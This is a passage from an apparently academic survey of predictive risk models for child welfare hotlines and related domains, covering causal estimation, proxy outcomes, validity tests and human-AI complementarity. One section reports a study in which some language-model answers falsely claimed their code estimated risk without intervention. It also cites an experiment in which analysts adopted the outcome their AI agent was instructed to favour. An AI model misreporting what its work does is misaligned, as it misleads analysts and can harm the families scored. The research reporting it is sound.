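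Releasing a defendant or approving a loan makes the bad outcome possible. A judge needs to know the risk of a new offence if the defendant is released, and a lender needs to know the risk of default if the applicant gets the loan. If $D=1$ means granting the opportunity, both risks are $E[Y(1) \mid X]$. The other potential outcome, $Y(0)$, is usually known, since nobody defaults on a loan they never received. In child welfare, both potential outcomes are uncertain, because a child can come to harm with or without an investigation.

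D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could test whether a model would avoid bad loans that its officers had approved, because it had repayment data for those loans. It had no direct way to test whether the model would find good borrowers whom the officers had turned away, because those applicants never received loans.

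Using the wrong outcome can also make a good model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where every tutored student passes an exam, but only boys attend tutoring because it clashes with girls' sports practice. A model correctly predicts which students of either sex would fail without a tutor. Some of the boys it flags pass because they were tutored, and a conventional audit counts them as false alarms. The audit would wrongly make the model look biased against boys.

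### Estimating the risk without intervention

Developers can estimate $E[Y(0) \mid X]$ by fitting a model only to the cases in which the agency did not act:

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y(0) \mid X, D=0] = E[Y \mid X, D=0].$$

Suppose Group A has 100 families. The county left 20 of them alone, and 8 of those 20 had a second report, which gives the correct rate of 40 percent.

The alternative, inverse-propensity weighting, counts each of those 20 families several times so that they also stand in for the families the county helped. Each weight is one divided by $p_0(X)$, the probability that the agency would leave a family with those records alone:

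$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[wY \mid X], \qquad w = \frac{1\{D=0\}}{p_0(X)}.$$

The term $1\{D=0\}$ equals one for families the agency left alone and zero for the rest. In Group A, $p_0$ is 0.2, so each family left alone counts five times. Their second reports, 8 in total, become 40 out of 100, which again gives 40 percent.

In a real database almost every family has its own combination of records, so developers cannot simply count within groups. The regression then depends on a good model of outcomes, and the weights depend on a good model of past decisions. Coston and colleagues combine the two in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate. For the average risk without intervention across $n$ cases, it is

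$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i) + \frac{1-D_i}{\hat{p}_0(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat{s}_0$ is the regression's prediction and $\hat{p}_0$ is the estimated probability that the agency left the case alone. The second term uses the untreated cases to correct the regression's errors. For standard parametric models, the estimate remains sound in large samples if either the regression or the model of past decisions has the right form.

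All of these methods need the same assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision the agency made. Researchers usually also assume that a decision about one family does not affect another. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable for investigations. Overlap means that, for every kind of family, the agency sometimes took no action. It fails for the urgent reports that Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate, but developers can exclude those cases because staff do not need a score when the law has already decided.

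The third assumption, ignorability, is the hardest to defend. It requires that, among families with the same $X$, the agency's decision be unrelated to what would have happened if it had not acted. Nobody can test this with the records alone, because nobody observes what would have happened to the families the agency helped if it had not helped them.

### When staff acted on information outside the model

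In a hypothetical set of 100 reports on families with identical records, half come with an alarming phone call and half with a reassuring one. The team screens in 80 percent of the alarming reports and 20 percent of the reassuring ones.

| Call (Z) | Reports | Risk if screened out | Number screened out | Second reports among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Reassuring | 50 | 10% | 40 | 4 |
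| All | 100 | 30% | 50 | 9 |

A model without information from the calls should estimate these families' risk at 30 percent, the average across both kinds of call. Regression on the screened-out cases gives 9 out of 50, or 18 percent. Weighting gives the same estimate. The team screened out half of the reports, so each screened-out report counts twice, which makes 18 out of 100. A more perceptive team would make the error larger. If it screened in every alarming report and screened out some reassuring ones, the estimate would fall to 10 percent.

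Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, derive a formula for this bias. For a $Z$ with separate categories, such as the two kinds of call, it is

$$\sum_z E[Y(0) \mid x,z]\,\big[P(z \mid x, D=0) - P(z \mid x)\big].$$

Alarming calls make up half of all reports but only a fifth of the screened-out ones. The bias is therefore 50% × (0.2 − 0.5) + 10% × (0.8 − 0.5), or −12 percentage points.

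Coston and colleagues (2020) also propose a remedy for cases where the missing information is in the old files but the model cannot use it when a new report arrives. For instance, a county may record its calls but have no software to process them in time for the decision. An agency may refuse to use race as an input, even though race may have influenced past screening.

The simplest form of the remedy has two stages. The developer first fits a model to the screened-out cases using both the records and the calls. In this example, it estimates risks of 50 and 10 percent. The developer then applies those estimates to all 100 reports, including the ones the team screened in, and trains a second model to predict them from the records alone. The second model gives a risk of 30 percent. The researchers' preferred version adds a doubly robust correction to the estimates that the second model learns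 to predict.

The remedy works only if the old files contain everything important that guided the decision. If a worker acted on a caller's tone of voice and wrote nothing down, the data are consistent with a range of answers. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 50 screened-in families might have had a second report without the investigation, so the risk for all 100 lies between 9 and 59 percent, a range too wide to help a hotline.

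*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends narrowing such ranges with explicit assumptions about how much the two sets of cases could differ, and reporting the range instead of a single number. If the screened-in families' risk without intervention was between one and three times that of the screened-out families, the range shrinks to between 18 and 36 percent. Someone who knows the hotline has to justify the figure of three. Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can sometimes narrow the range further. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range of answers when a judge has information beyond the recorded variables, unless it adds similar assumptions.

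### A test on Allegheny County's records

In a 2019 paper, Coston and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. They predicted a second report within six months, because foster care records could not show what happens without an investigation. One model used every case and so estimated risk under past practice, while the other used the screened-out cases to estimate risk without an investigation. Both had more than 1,000 variables, including the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings of risk and danger. Ignorability is therefore more plausible here than for a model with no information from the call.

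Which model looked better depended on the test. The model of past practice looked better when tested against the recorded outcomes, and the two seemed about equally good on the screened-out cases alone. The model of risk without intervention did better on the doubly robust test, which estimates performance across all the cases and indicated that the model of past practice underestimated that risk. In a separate simulation, where the researchers knew both potential outcomes for every case, testing against recorded outcomes also made the wrong model look better.

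The researchers had no such known correct answers for the real families, so they also checked the scores against what social workers did later. If the county still screened in about half of its calls but chose them by score, the model of past practice would screen out nearly 50 percent of the cases that had ended in foster care. The model of risk without intervention would screen out 27 percent. In ranking cases by later placement, the first model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second had an AUC of 0.62.

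This check assumes that workers tend to place the children who are in most danger, so the doubts about foster care as a measure of harm apply here too. An AUC of 0.62 is also modest. The researchers avoided selective labels by switching to second reports, but this introduced a different problem, because neighbours and teachers are more likely to report families they see often. Still, both models had the same inputs and predicted the same outcome, so the comparison is good evidence that ignoring past decisions can badly distort a hotline model.

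### Why the level of risk differs from the benefit of acting

Correcting for past decisions would put Group A above Group B, as it should be. But even a perfect estimate of risk without intervention does not tell an agency how much good it would do by acting. That is the difference between the two potential outcomes:

$$E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X].$$

A third group, Group C, has a 60 percent risk of a second report without help and 55 percent with it. An agency that ranks by risk will help Group C first. If it can help 100 families, it will prevent 5 second reports in Group C, when it could have prevented 30 in Group A.

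Liu and colleagues describe an American unemployment insurance programme that scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment services. In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues built a more accurate model of benefit duration than other states had used, but found that predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Predicting duration even more accurately would therefore not have made the programme more effective.

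For a time, Cook County, Illinois, recommended supervised release with electronic monitoring for defendants above a certain risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants. The estimated effect was also larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants. A single risk threshold could therefore put people under surveillance who gained little from it. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and do not draw firm policy conclusions.

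Risk and benefit sometimes coincide. If a subsidy prevented homelessness for nearly everyone who received it, the people most likely to lose their homes would gain the most from it, and predicting risk would be enough to identify them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Los Angeles programme, which uses predictions to offer people substantial cash help before they become homeless, may come close to this.

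An agency can also have good reasons to put need first. It may believe that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even if it does less for them. Child protection agencies have a duty to respond whenever they have strong grounds to suspect that a child is in danger, even when an investigation is unlikely to change much. Benefit is also harder to estimate than need, because it requires good estimates of what would happen both with help and without it. Decision-makers may consider both need and benefit, and Grimon and Mills found some evidence that Colorado's hotline teams do.

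### Language models that write prediction code

Analysts increasingly ask large language models (LLMs) to write the code for a predictive model, which can leave the choice of what to predict to the LLM. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 LLMs from OpenAI and Anthropic would account for past decisions. They ran six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

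Each request described a dataset, listed its variables, showed ten rows and asked for Python code. The child welfare version used synthetic hotline records and asked for a model to predict second reports and "inform future screening decisions". It also included the fact that screened-in families had received services. A healthcare version dealt with patients' costs and an extra-care programme, and an employment version with earnings and job training.

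The researchers wrote seven versions of each request. The first gave no further guidance. The next three explained in plain language how the agency would use the predictions and how its decisions might affect outcomes, each stating the target more explicitly than the one before. The fifth gave the target in mathematical notation and told the model to assume ignorability, the sixth told it to train only on untreated cases, and the seventh combined the fifth and sixth. Each model answered every version 30 times for each dataset. The table shows how often the code used a method that estimates the outcome without intervention.

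| Guidance in the request | Models tested | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description, target left implicit | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description, target left implicit | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

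Without guidance, the newer models differed greatly. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 used a suitable method in 24 of 30 answers and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because that dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, so the models may have been trained on discussions of it.

With no guidance, 57 percent of the newer models' child welfare answers explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but did not account for this in the code, compared with 40 percent in healthcare and 14 percent in employment. Of the 86 such answers in child welfare, 63 warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. Since the request literally asked for a model of second reports, an answer with this warning is arguably an accurate response to a badly posed question. But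 it would still give the hotline the wrong score if the analyst skipped the warning.

Some answers gave no such warning and wrongly presented their results as estimates of the right quantity. One described its model as ranking children by their risk if the agency did not screen them in, although the code had used the outcomes of both screened-in and screened-out children. Under the three plain-language versions, 8.1 percent of the older models' answers contained misleading claims about the target, compared with 0.15 percent of the newer models'. Reviewers can't count on analysts to notice such errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

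The study's scores are based on reading the code, not running it. Another language model did most of the scoring, and in the main check on the newer models it agreed with an author about the code in 104 of 105 answers. The scores measure how often the models chose a suitable method, not how much harm a wrong choice would do. In the healthcare data, only about 0.9 percent of patients were in the programme, so leaving them in the training data would probably change most predictions very little. In the child welfare data, the agency had screened in about half of the cases.

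Even the suitable methods depend on assumptions such as ignorability, and how often the models mentioned any of them depended on the request. When the request described the setting in plain language, the newer models usually named at least one. When it only told the models to train on untreated cases, just 2.4 percent of the older models' suitable answers and 21 percent of the newer models' named an assumption. An analyst could therefore train on untreated cases as instructed, using working code, and still get the 18 percent estimate for families whose real risk is 30 percent.

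## Choosing and testing the outcome to predict

An analyst who accounts for past decisions correctly still has to choose which recorded event should stand for serious harm. Guerdan and colleagues separate this choice from the rest of the modelling by dividing the work into two steps. In the measurement step, developers turn the records they have into a stand-in for $Y^*$, written here as $M$. In the prediction step, they train a model to estimate $M$ from the information that will be available when a new report arrives:

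$$M = F_m(X, Z_r, D, Y), \qquad \hat{M} = F_p(X).$$

Here $Z_r$ is information in the old files that the model won't have when it is used, such as notes of past calls. Developers can learn $F_p$ from data, but they have to assume $F_m$ because no file contains $Y^*$.

Allegheny County's model set $M = Y$, the simplest measurement step, which counts a child who enters foster care within two years as harmed and every other child as safe. The methods for estimating risk without intervention replace $Y$ with $Y(0)$ but still assume that the recorded event captures what the agency cares about.

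Testing a model on cases held out of the training data checks only how well it predicts $M$, because those cases contain $M$ and not $Y^*$. The model can therefore score well even if $M$ is a poor measure of $Y^*$.

### Why Allegheny County chose foster care

Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, give two reasons for predicting placement in foster care. First, they considered placement a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and the county could observe it directly. Second, hotline staff do not decide placements. If the model had predicted something the staff controlled, a high score might have led them to bring about the predicted outcome, and later versions of the model would have learned from the result.

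The first version of the tool also showed the chance of another report if staff screened the child out. County leaders never accepted this second score. People report families again for many reasons that do not call for child protection, and the county reviewed the model's scores for past cases and found the risk of another report a poor guide to whether an investigation was worthwhile. At the end of 2014, after the period covered by the training data, Pennsylvania also widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, so the model would have underestimated the number of new reports.

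Placement is probably a closer proxy for serious harm than a new report is, but the county can observe new reports even about families it did not investigate.

### Checks on the measurement step

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment called the oracle test. Suppose an oracle could tell the county with certainty which children would enter foster care within two years. Any remaining worry would have to be about something other than the prediction's accuracy. For example, the 2019 model's lower AUC for Black children would no longer matter, but any racial bias in the removals would still matter.

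If the oracle said that the girl with the bruise would not enter care, the team would still not know whether someone was hurting her without the county ever finding out, or whether a visit would help. If it said that she would enter care, the reason might be a court's readiness to remove children from poor but safe homes. The oracle test needs no data and can expose problems before anyone builds a model, but it does not measure how large they are, and it finds only the problems its users think of.

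Developers who have data on several outcomes can train a model to predict one and test how well it predicts the others, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. A child welfare agency, for example, might have records of confirmed allegations, services, placements and hospital visits. If a model trained to predict placements also predicts the other three well, placement is more likely to reflect something all four outcomes share.

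That common element could still be an error. In the earlier example, foster care records rank Family B, whose true risk is 30 percent, above Family A, whose true risk is 40 percent. Suppose that in families like A, investigators wrongly confirm allegations for 5 percent of safe children and miss 40 percent of real cases, while in families like B they wrongly confirm allegations for 20 percent of safe children and miss 15 percent of real cases. The recorded risk of a confirmed allegation is then 27 percent for Family A and 39.5 percent for Family B. Both outcomes rank the families in the wrong order, but their agreement would make the ranking seem correct. Outcomes recorded outside the agency, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used, are a stronger check because they are less likely to contain the same errors.

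Sensitivity analysis measures how much error a conclusion can tolerate. Suppose a county's records show a 20 percent risk for one family and 30 percent for another, every recorded case is real, and the agency misses 20 percent of real cases in families like the second. The second family's true risk is then 37.5 percent. The first family is in more danger only if the agency misses more than about 47 percent of real cases in families like the first. The calculation does not show the actual miss rate, but people who know the county can judge whether it is likely to be that high.

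If developers know the error rates from an outside study, they can correct for them during training. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions, called a loss. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss when the true answer is yes and $\ell_0$ the loss when it is no. With $a$ as the rate of false records and $b$ as the rate of missed cases, Guerdan and colleagues use

$$\tilde{\ell}_1 = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_1 - b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde{\ell}_0 = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_0 - a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

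for children with and without the recorded event. If there are no false records and the agency misses half of the real cases, these become $2\ell_1 - \ell_0$ and $\ell_0$. Of two similar children who come to harm, one on average has a record and the other does not. Their losses add up to $2\ell_1$, the same total that perfect records would give.

The researchers combine this correction with weights that account for past decisions, so they must also assume ignorability and overlap. The basic version assumes the same error rates for every family that received the same decision, so it would not rank Families A and B correctly. Developers could extend it if they knew each group's error rates.

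Some organisations can observe the real outcome for a sample of cases. Meta, for instance, can ask reviewers to check whether posts that software has classified as scams really are scams. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's procedure for comparing proxies with such labels. Analysts first check whether the labelled cases represent the whole population, since a review queue contains too many posts that someone has already flagged. They then compare the proxy with the real outcome for individual cases, for overall estimates, and across different periods or places. In two of the six applications the paper details, analysts rejected every candidate proxy. The researchers also prove that a standard correction increases the error when the proxy was already adequate, so analysts should correct a proxy only after finding a fault in it.

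A child protection agency could try something similar by asking experts to study a random sample of files in depth. Their judgements might be better than a placement record, but the experts would still miss any harm that left no trace in the files.

### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Coston developed a formal test for whether a score predicts something it should not. The test checks discriminant validity, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture a different concept. For example, a depression questionnaire should not mainly identify people with chronic pain.

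The analyst first chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and an impermissible proxy, which the score should not predict. For a law school admissions model, grades and passing the bar exam are permissible, while race and gender are impermissible. Some correlation with race is acceptable, because past inequality may have linked race to academic success. But the model has a problem if it predicts race at least as well as it predicts success.

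The analyst then converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using cases set aside for this purpose. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating the score to how often the outcome occurs. Next, the analyst calculates each person's loss for each outcome. With log loss, this is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to what happened, so a confident mistake produces the largest loss.

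The null hypothesis is that the average loss for the impermissible proxy, $\tilde{Y}$, is no higher than the loss for at least one permissible proxy $Y_j$:

$$H_0: \quad E[L_{\tilde{Y}}] \le E[L_{Y_j}] \ \text{ for some } j.$$

The model passes if the analyst can reject this hypothesis. With one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to see whether the differences tend to be positive. With several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible proxy ranks worse than it would if the labels were shuffled at random.

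Coston applied the test to three law school models, all trained to predict whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. Two included an adjustment meant to remove information about race or gender. She also used data from Broward County, Florida, to test whether the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants, measured anything beyond a defendant's youth or race.

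| Score | Permissible proxies | Impermissible proxy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law school model | Two measures of grades, bar passage | Gender | About 0 | Pass |
| Ordinary law school model | Same | Race | About 1 | No pass |
| Model adjusted for gender | Same | Gender | About 0 | Pass |
| Model adjusted for race | Same | Race | About 1 | No pass |
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years | Age under 25 | About 1 | No pass |
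| COMPAS | Same | Race | 0.0255 | No pass |

The last result narrowly missed the 0.025 threshold, which Coston had lowered from the usual 0.05 because she was running two tests on COMPAS.

Failing the test is inconclusive, because the test limits how often an unsound model passes but not how often a sound one fails. Suppose an agency tests 100 models, of which 80 are sound, and has so little data that half of the sound ones fail. If 19 of the 20 unsound models also fail, 40 of the 59 models that fail are sound. Coston recommends collecting more data after a failure and, if the model still fails, reconsidering the outcome and the purpose of the prediction. Repeatedly adjusting the model until it passes would make the result meaningless.

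Coston calibrates each outcome separately so that differences in how common the outcomes are (their base rates) do not distort the comparison, but calibrated losses still depend on base rates. In the law school data, 93 percent of students were white and about half had above-median grades. After calibration, a score that contains no information about anyone would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would appear to predict race much better. Measuring how much a score improves on predicting the base rate for each outcome would avoid this problem.

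The ordinary law school model seems to contain a lot of information about race. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The case against the model adjusted for race is weaker. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.14 to 0.21 with the academic outcomes, although correlations also tend to be small when nearly everyone is in one group. For COMPAS, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25. Being under 25 was less common than re-arrest, which would have made the test harder to pass.

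A score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime, so a clear pass would still leave the main question about COMPAS open. A county could similarly test whether its score predicts foster care better than it predicts receipt of public benefits. A pass would be some reassurance that the model does more than identify poor families, but it would not show that foster care placements reflect danger.

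### Learning from decisions on which experts agree

Past staff decisions are another possible source for the measurement step. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses these decisions as training labels where experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere.

Usually only one worker has screened each report, so the researchers have to infer agreement. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the records and look for cases where the predicted probability of one decision is at least 95 percent. A probability that high could come from one worker's habits, for instance if the same person handles most night calls. The researchers therefore estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. They keep a case if many workers influence the prediction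 in the same direction, or if no single worker affects it noticeably. The new label is the decision $D$ for the cases they keep and $Y$ for the rest.

This also supplies labels for some children whose outcomes the agency never sees. If workers always screen out a certain kind of report, there are no foster care outcomes to learn from, but the workers' agreement suggests the risk is low. But the method cannot teach the model what workers learn from calls. When a decision depends on the call, it can't be predicted from the records alone with 95 percent certainty, so the method leaves it out.

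De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on 46,544 Allegheny County referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had a screening score. They compared models trained on foster care placement, on workers' decisions, and on the combined labels. They checked how many of each model's highest-scoring investigated cases had ended in placement, in a confirmed allegation, or in an offer of services. The model trained on workers' decisions was much better than the foster care model at finding confirmed allegations and offers of services, but much worse at predicting placement. The combined model did considerably better than the foster care model on confirmed allegations and services, and about as well on placement.

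So workers were apparently responding to kinds of risk that foster care records miss. But the same agency confirms allegations and offers services. If its investigators share a mistaken belief with hotline workers, these outcomes will make the workers look right. The test also covers only reports that the workers chose to investigate.

The method's main weakness is bias that the experts share, because their agreement looks the same in the data whether they are right or wrong. The researchers examined this in a simulation based on emergency department records, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but older patients and those in severe pain also needed priority. The table gives each model's AUC for true need.

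| How the experts decided | Trained on admissions only | Trained on combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate except for one group, in which they missed 72% of those in need | 0.796 | 0.860 |
| Half of the experts turned away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turned away 80% of the women in need | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turned away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method worked even when the experts were severely biased, as long as their decisions remained somewhat unpredictable. When every expert turned away every woman, it treated the bias as certain knowledge. At a hotline, the equivalent would be a belief so widespread that workers nearly always investigated a certain kind of family, whatever the caller said.

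De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether adding the experts' labels greatly changes how often the model selects each group. In the simulation, the change was far larger in the last case than in the others. In Allegheny County, Black children were involved in 52.4 percent of the investigated cases that the foster care model ranked in the top quarter, and in 50.9 percent of those that the combined model ranked there. This small difference suggests that the new labels added little racial bias, but it cannot rule out bias already present in both sets of labels.

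### Whether agencies should use such predictions at all

Some critics doubt that better outcomes and tests can rescue these models. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person on the basis of the prediction. They raise seven objections:

- Predicting an outcome well does not reveal which intervention would help.
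- The predicted outcome differs from the real goal.
- The training data differ from the population the model will score.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- Error rates differ between groups in ways that technical changes cannot fully fix.
- People cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the promised saving.
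- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

The researchers looked for all seven problems in eight systems, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's tool, and reported at least partial evidence of every problem in every system. They argue that the problems come from the way developers build such models, so new systems will probably have them too. Agencies should therefore presume that a proposed system is illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. At present, the public has to prove that each system does harm.

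"Partial evidence" sometimes means findings about a similar system or the researchers' own reasoning, so the 56 results are not equally strong. For example, to argue that the Allegheny tool's predictions are limited, the researchers cite a study that tried to predict other outcomes for a different group of children. They also say their argument applies less strongly when a person uses a prediction as one factor among several, as hotline staff do.

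Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a predicted risk of accidents, to show how odd the practice would look in an unfamiliar setting. Wealthy neighbourhoods get more licences, and rejected teenagers never learn why. The state could go back to an age limit, but a county that can investigate only some reports has to choose among them somehow.

Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including simple published categories and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. American states used categories for the first Covid-19 vaccines, giving priority to groups such as health workers and older people. The public could understand and debate these rules, which could reward service as well as reflect risk. Pennsylvania already uses a category when it requires counties to investigate every urgent report. For the remaining reports, a lottery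 would be hard to defend if staff had good reason to think one child was in more danger than another.

The usual alternative to a score at a hotline is staff discretion, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe its faults. Reading the full history of everyone named in a call could take hours. Before the county had a score, staff might base one decision on a father's recent criminal record and ignore the same fact in another case. When the county reviewed cases that had ended in critical incidents, it found many families that had been reported repeatedly. Staff could defend each decision to screen out a call, but the full history showed that the agency should have stepped in. Such reviews start from cases that ended badly, so they cannot show how often cases with similar histories ended well.

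Wang and colleagues agree that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave its problems in place or cause other serious harm. The remaining disagreement is partly about who must produce the evidence, and when. Allegheny County had an inflated estimate of its tool's accuracy when it began using the tool, and Chouldechova and colleagues write that finding the error sooner would not have changed the county's decision to use it. The rule that Wang and colleagues propose would have required the county to have a sound estimate before using the tool, along with evidence that acting on the predictions would help children.

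## When people and models with different information can outperform either alone

To show that acting on a risk score helps children, a county has to compare the decisions its staff make with the score and without it. If the county might let the model decide some cases, it also needs the model's results. Staff with the score can do better than either staff without it or the model alone, because staff and the model have different information and make different mistakes, but they can also do worse than both.

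### What each side brings

When the teacher calls about the girl with the bruise, the worker hears the allegation and the teacher's tone of voice, and learns that the grandmother has recently stopped coming. The worker may also know that this school hardly ever calls. The model has the family's records and weighs them the same way every time. In Douglas County, Colorado, where Wildeman studied screening meetings, the model used 460 predictors.

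De-Arteaga and colleagues write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that many agencies let hotline staff search government databases partly because a call often contains too little information to establish whether a child is at risk. They say Allegheny County introduced its score because workers found the hundreds of facts in those databases hard to use systematically.

Staff can also know about upcoming events. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) quotes a child welfare consultant as saying of a child who was doing well, "we know that traumatic trigger is coming". The agency's assessment tool covered only the previous 30 days.

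*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts such differences by the part of the decision they affect. The table applies its four categories to a hotline.

| Part of the decision | Worker | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Thinks about harm itself and weighs several goals | Minimises errors in predicting a recorded proxy |
| Input | Hears the call and draws on a lifetime of varied experience | Has a fixed set of facts about many thousands of past cases |
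| Processing | Reasons about causes, which helps in unfamiliar cases but can suggest a cause that isn't there | Finds statistical patterns, which may fail when conditions change |
| Output | Can phone the teacher for more information, but may judge the same case differently on another day | Quickly gives the same score to the same records |

The taxonomy identifies where combining people and models might help, but does not show that doing so will help. A worker who is unsure can get more information, unlike a model, which can only score the information it receives. This advantage, included in the taxonomy's fourth row, is easy to miss when comparing accuracy.

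### Complementary performance and the value of information

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give a formal definition of complementary performance. Let $L_H$ be the average loss, or penalty for error, when the person decides alone, $L_A$ the loss when the model decides alone, and $L_{HA}$ the loss when the person decides with the model's help. Performance is complementary if

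$$L_{HA} < \min(L_H, L_A).$$

A team can meet this standard even if it is wrong 45 percent of the time, as long as the person alone is wrong 48 percent of the time and the model alone 50 percent. The team can also do better on average but worse for one group of families. Nobody can calculate the three losses until the outcomes are known, so a worker cannot use the definition to decide whether to trust today's score.

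To see where a gain could come from, it helps to separate the information a prediction contains from the way people use it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information $S$ as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it:

$$v(S) = L_0 - \min_{\delta} E[L(Y, \delta(S))].$$

Here $L_0$ is the lowest loss possible with no information about the case, and $\delta$ is a rule that turns the information into a decision. If $H$ is what the worker knows and $A$ is the model's prediction, the marginal value of the prediction is what it adds to the worker's knowledge:

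$$v(A \mid H) = v(H, A) - v(H).$$

Suppose a child comes to serious harm exactly when two factors are present, one in the family's history that is available to the model and one in the present situation that only the worker can see. Each factor is present in half of families, independently of the other, so a quarter of the children come to harm. Let the loss be the squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and safety as 0.

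| Information | Best prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% for every child | 0.1875 |
| History only | 50% if the history factor is there, otherwise 0% | 0.125 |
| Present situation only | 50% if the present factor is there, otherwise 0% | 0.125 |
| Both | 100% if both factors are there, otherwise 0% | 0 |

On its own, the model's prediction is worth 0.1875 − 0.125 = 0.0625. It is worth twice as much, 0.125, to a worker who knows about the present situation. If the worker had also found the history factor in the file, the prediction would be worth nothing to them, though it would be just as accurate. The Colorado model's AUC of 0.76 is therefore a poor guide to how much the model could add to what staff know.

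Combining information can be especially valuable when a decision requires strong evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1 percent of people. A doctor and a model each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If one flags a patient before the other has looked, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient, it is 83.1 percent. If treatment requires a chance of at least 50 percent, a flag from one alone would not justify it, but flags from both would.

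An agency estimating these values would have trouble observing $H$, because nobody records everything a worker knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a measure that uses the worker's decisions instead. It calculates how much a perfectly rational decision-maker who could see those decisions would gain from also seeing the model's prediction. Analysts can reverse the calculation to measure what the workers' decisions add to the model's prediction. At a hotline, however, a decision to "screen in" or "screen out" conveys very little of what the worker knew, so the measure may count information the worker already had as a gain from the model.

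### Losing the gain when combining predictions

In the example with two factors, a worker who sees the present factor estimates the risk at 50 percent. If the model also gives 50 percent, the worker should conclude that harm is certain, but many people would see two estimates of 50 percent and settle on 50 percent.

A worker who always averaged the two estimates would have a loss of about 0.094. This is lower than 0.125, so the performance is complementary, but it achieves only a quarter of the available gain. Rastogi and colleagues study weighted averages in which the weight can differ from case to case, so the joint prediction always lies between the person's and the model's. Even with the best possible weight for every child, the loss would be 0.0625, because when both estimates are 50, any weighted average is also 50, while the correct prediction is 100.

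Amin and colleagues prove a general result for squared loss and several similar measures:

$$L_H - L_{HA} = v(A \mid H) - E\big[L(\delta^*, \hat\delta)\big].$$

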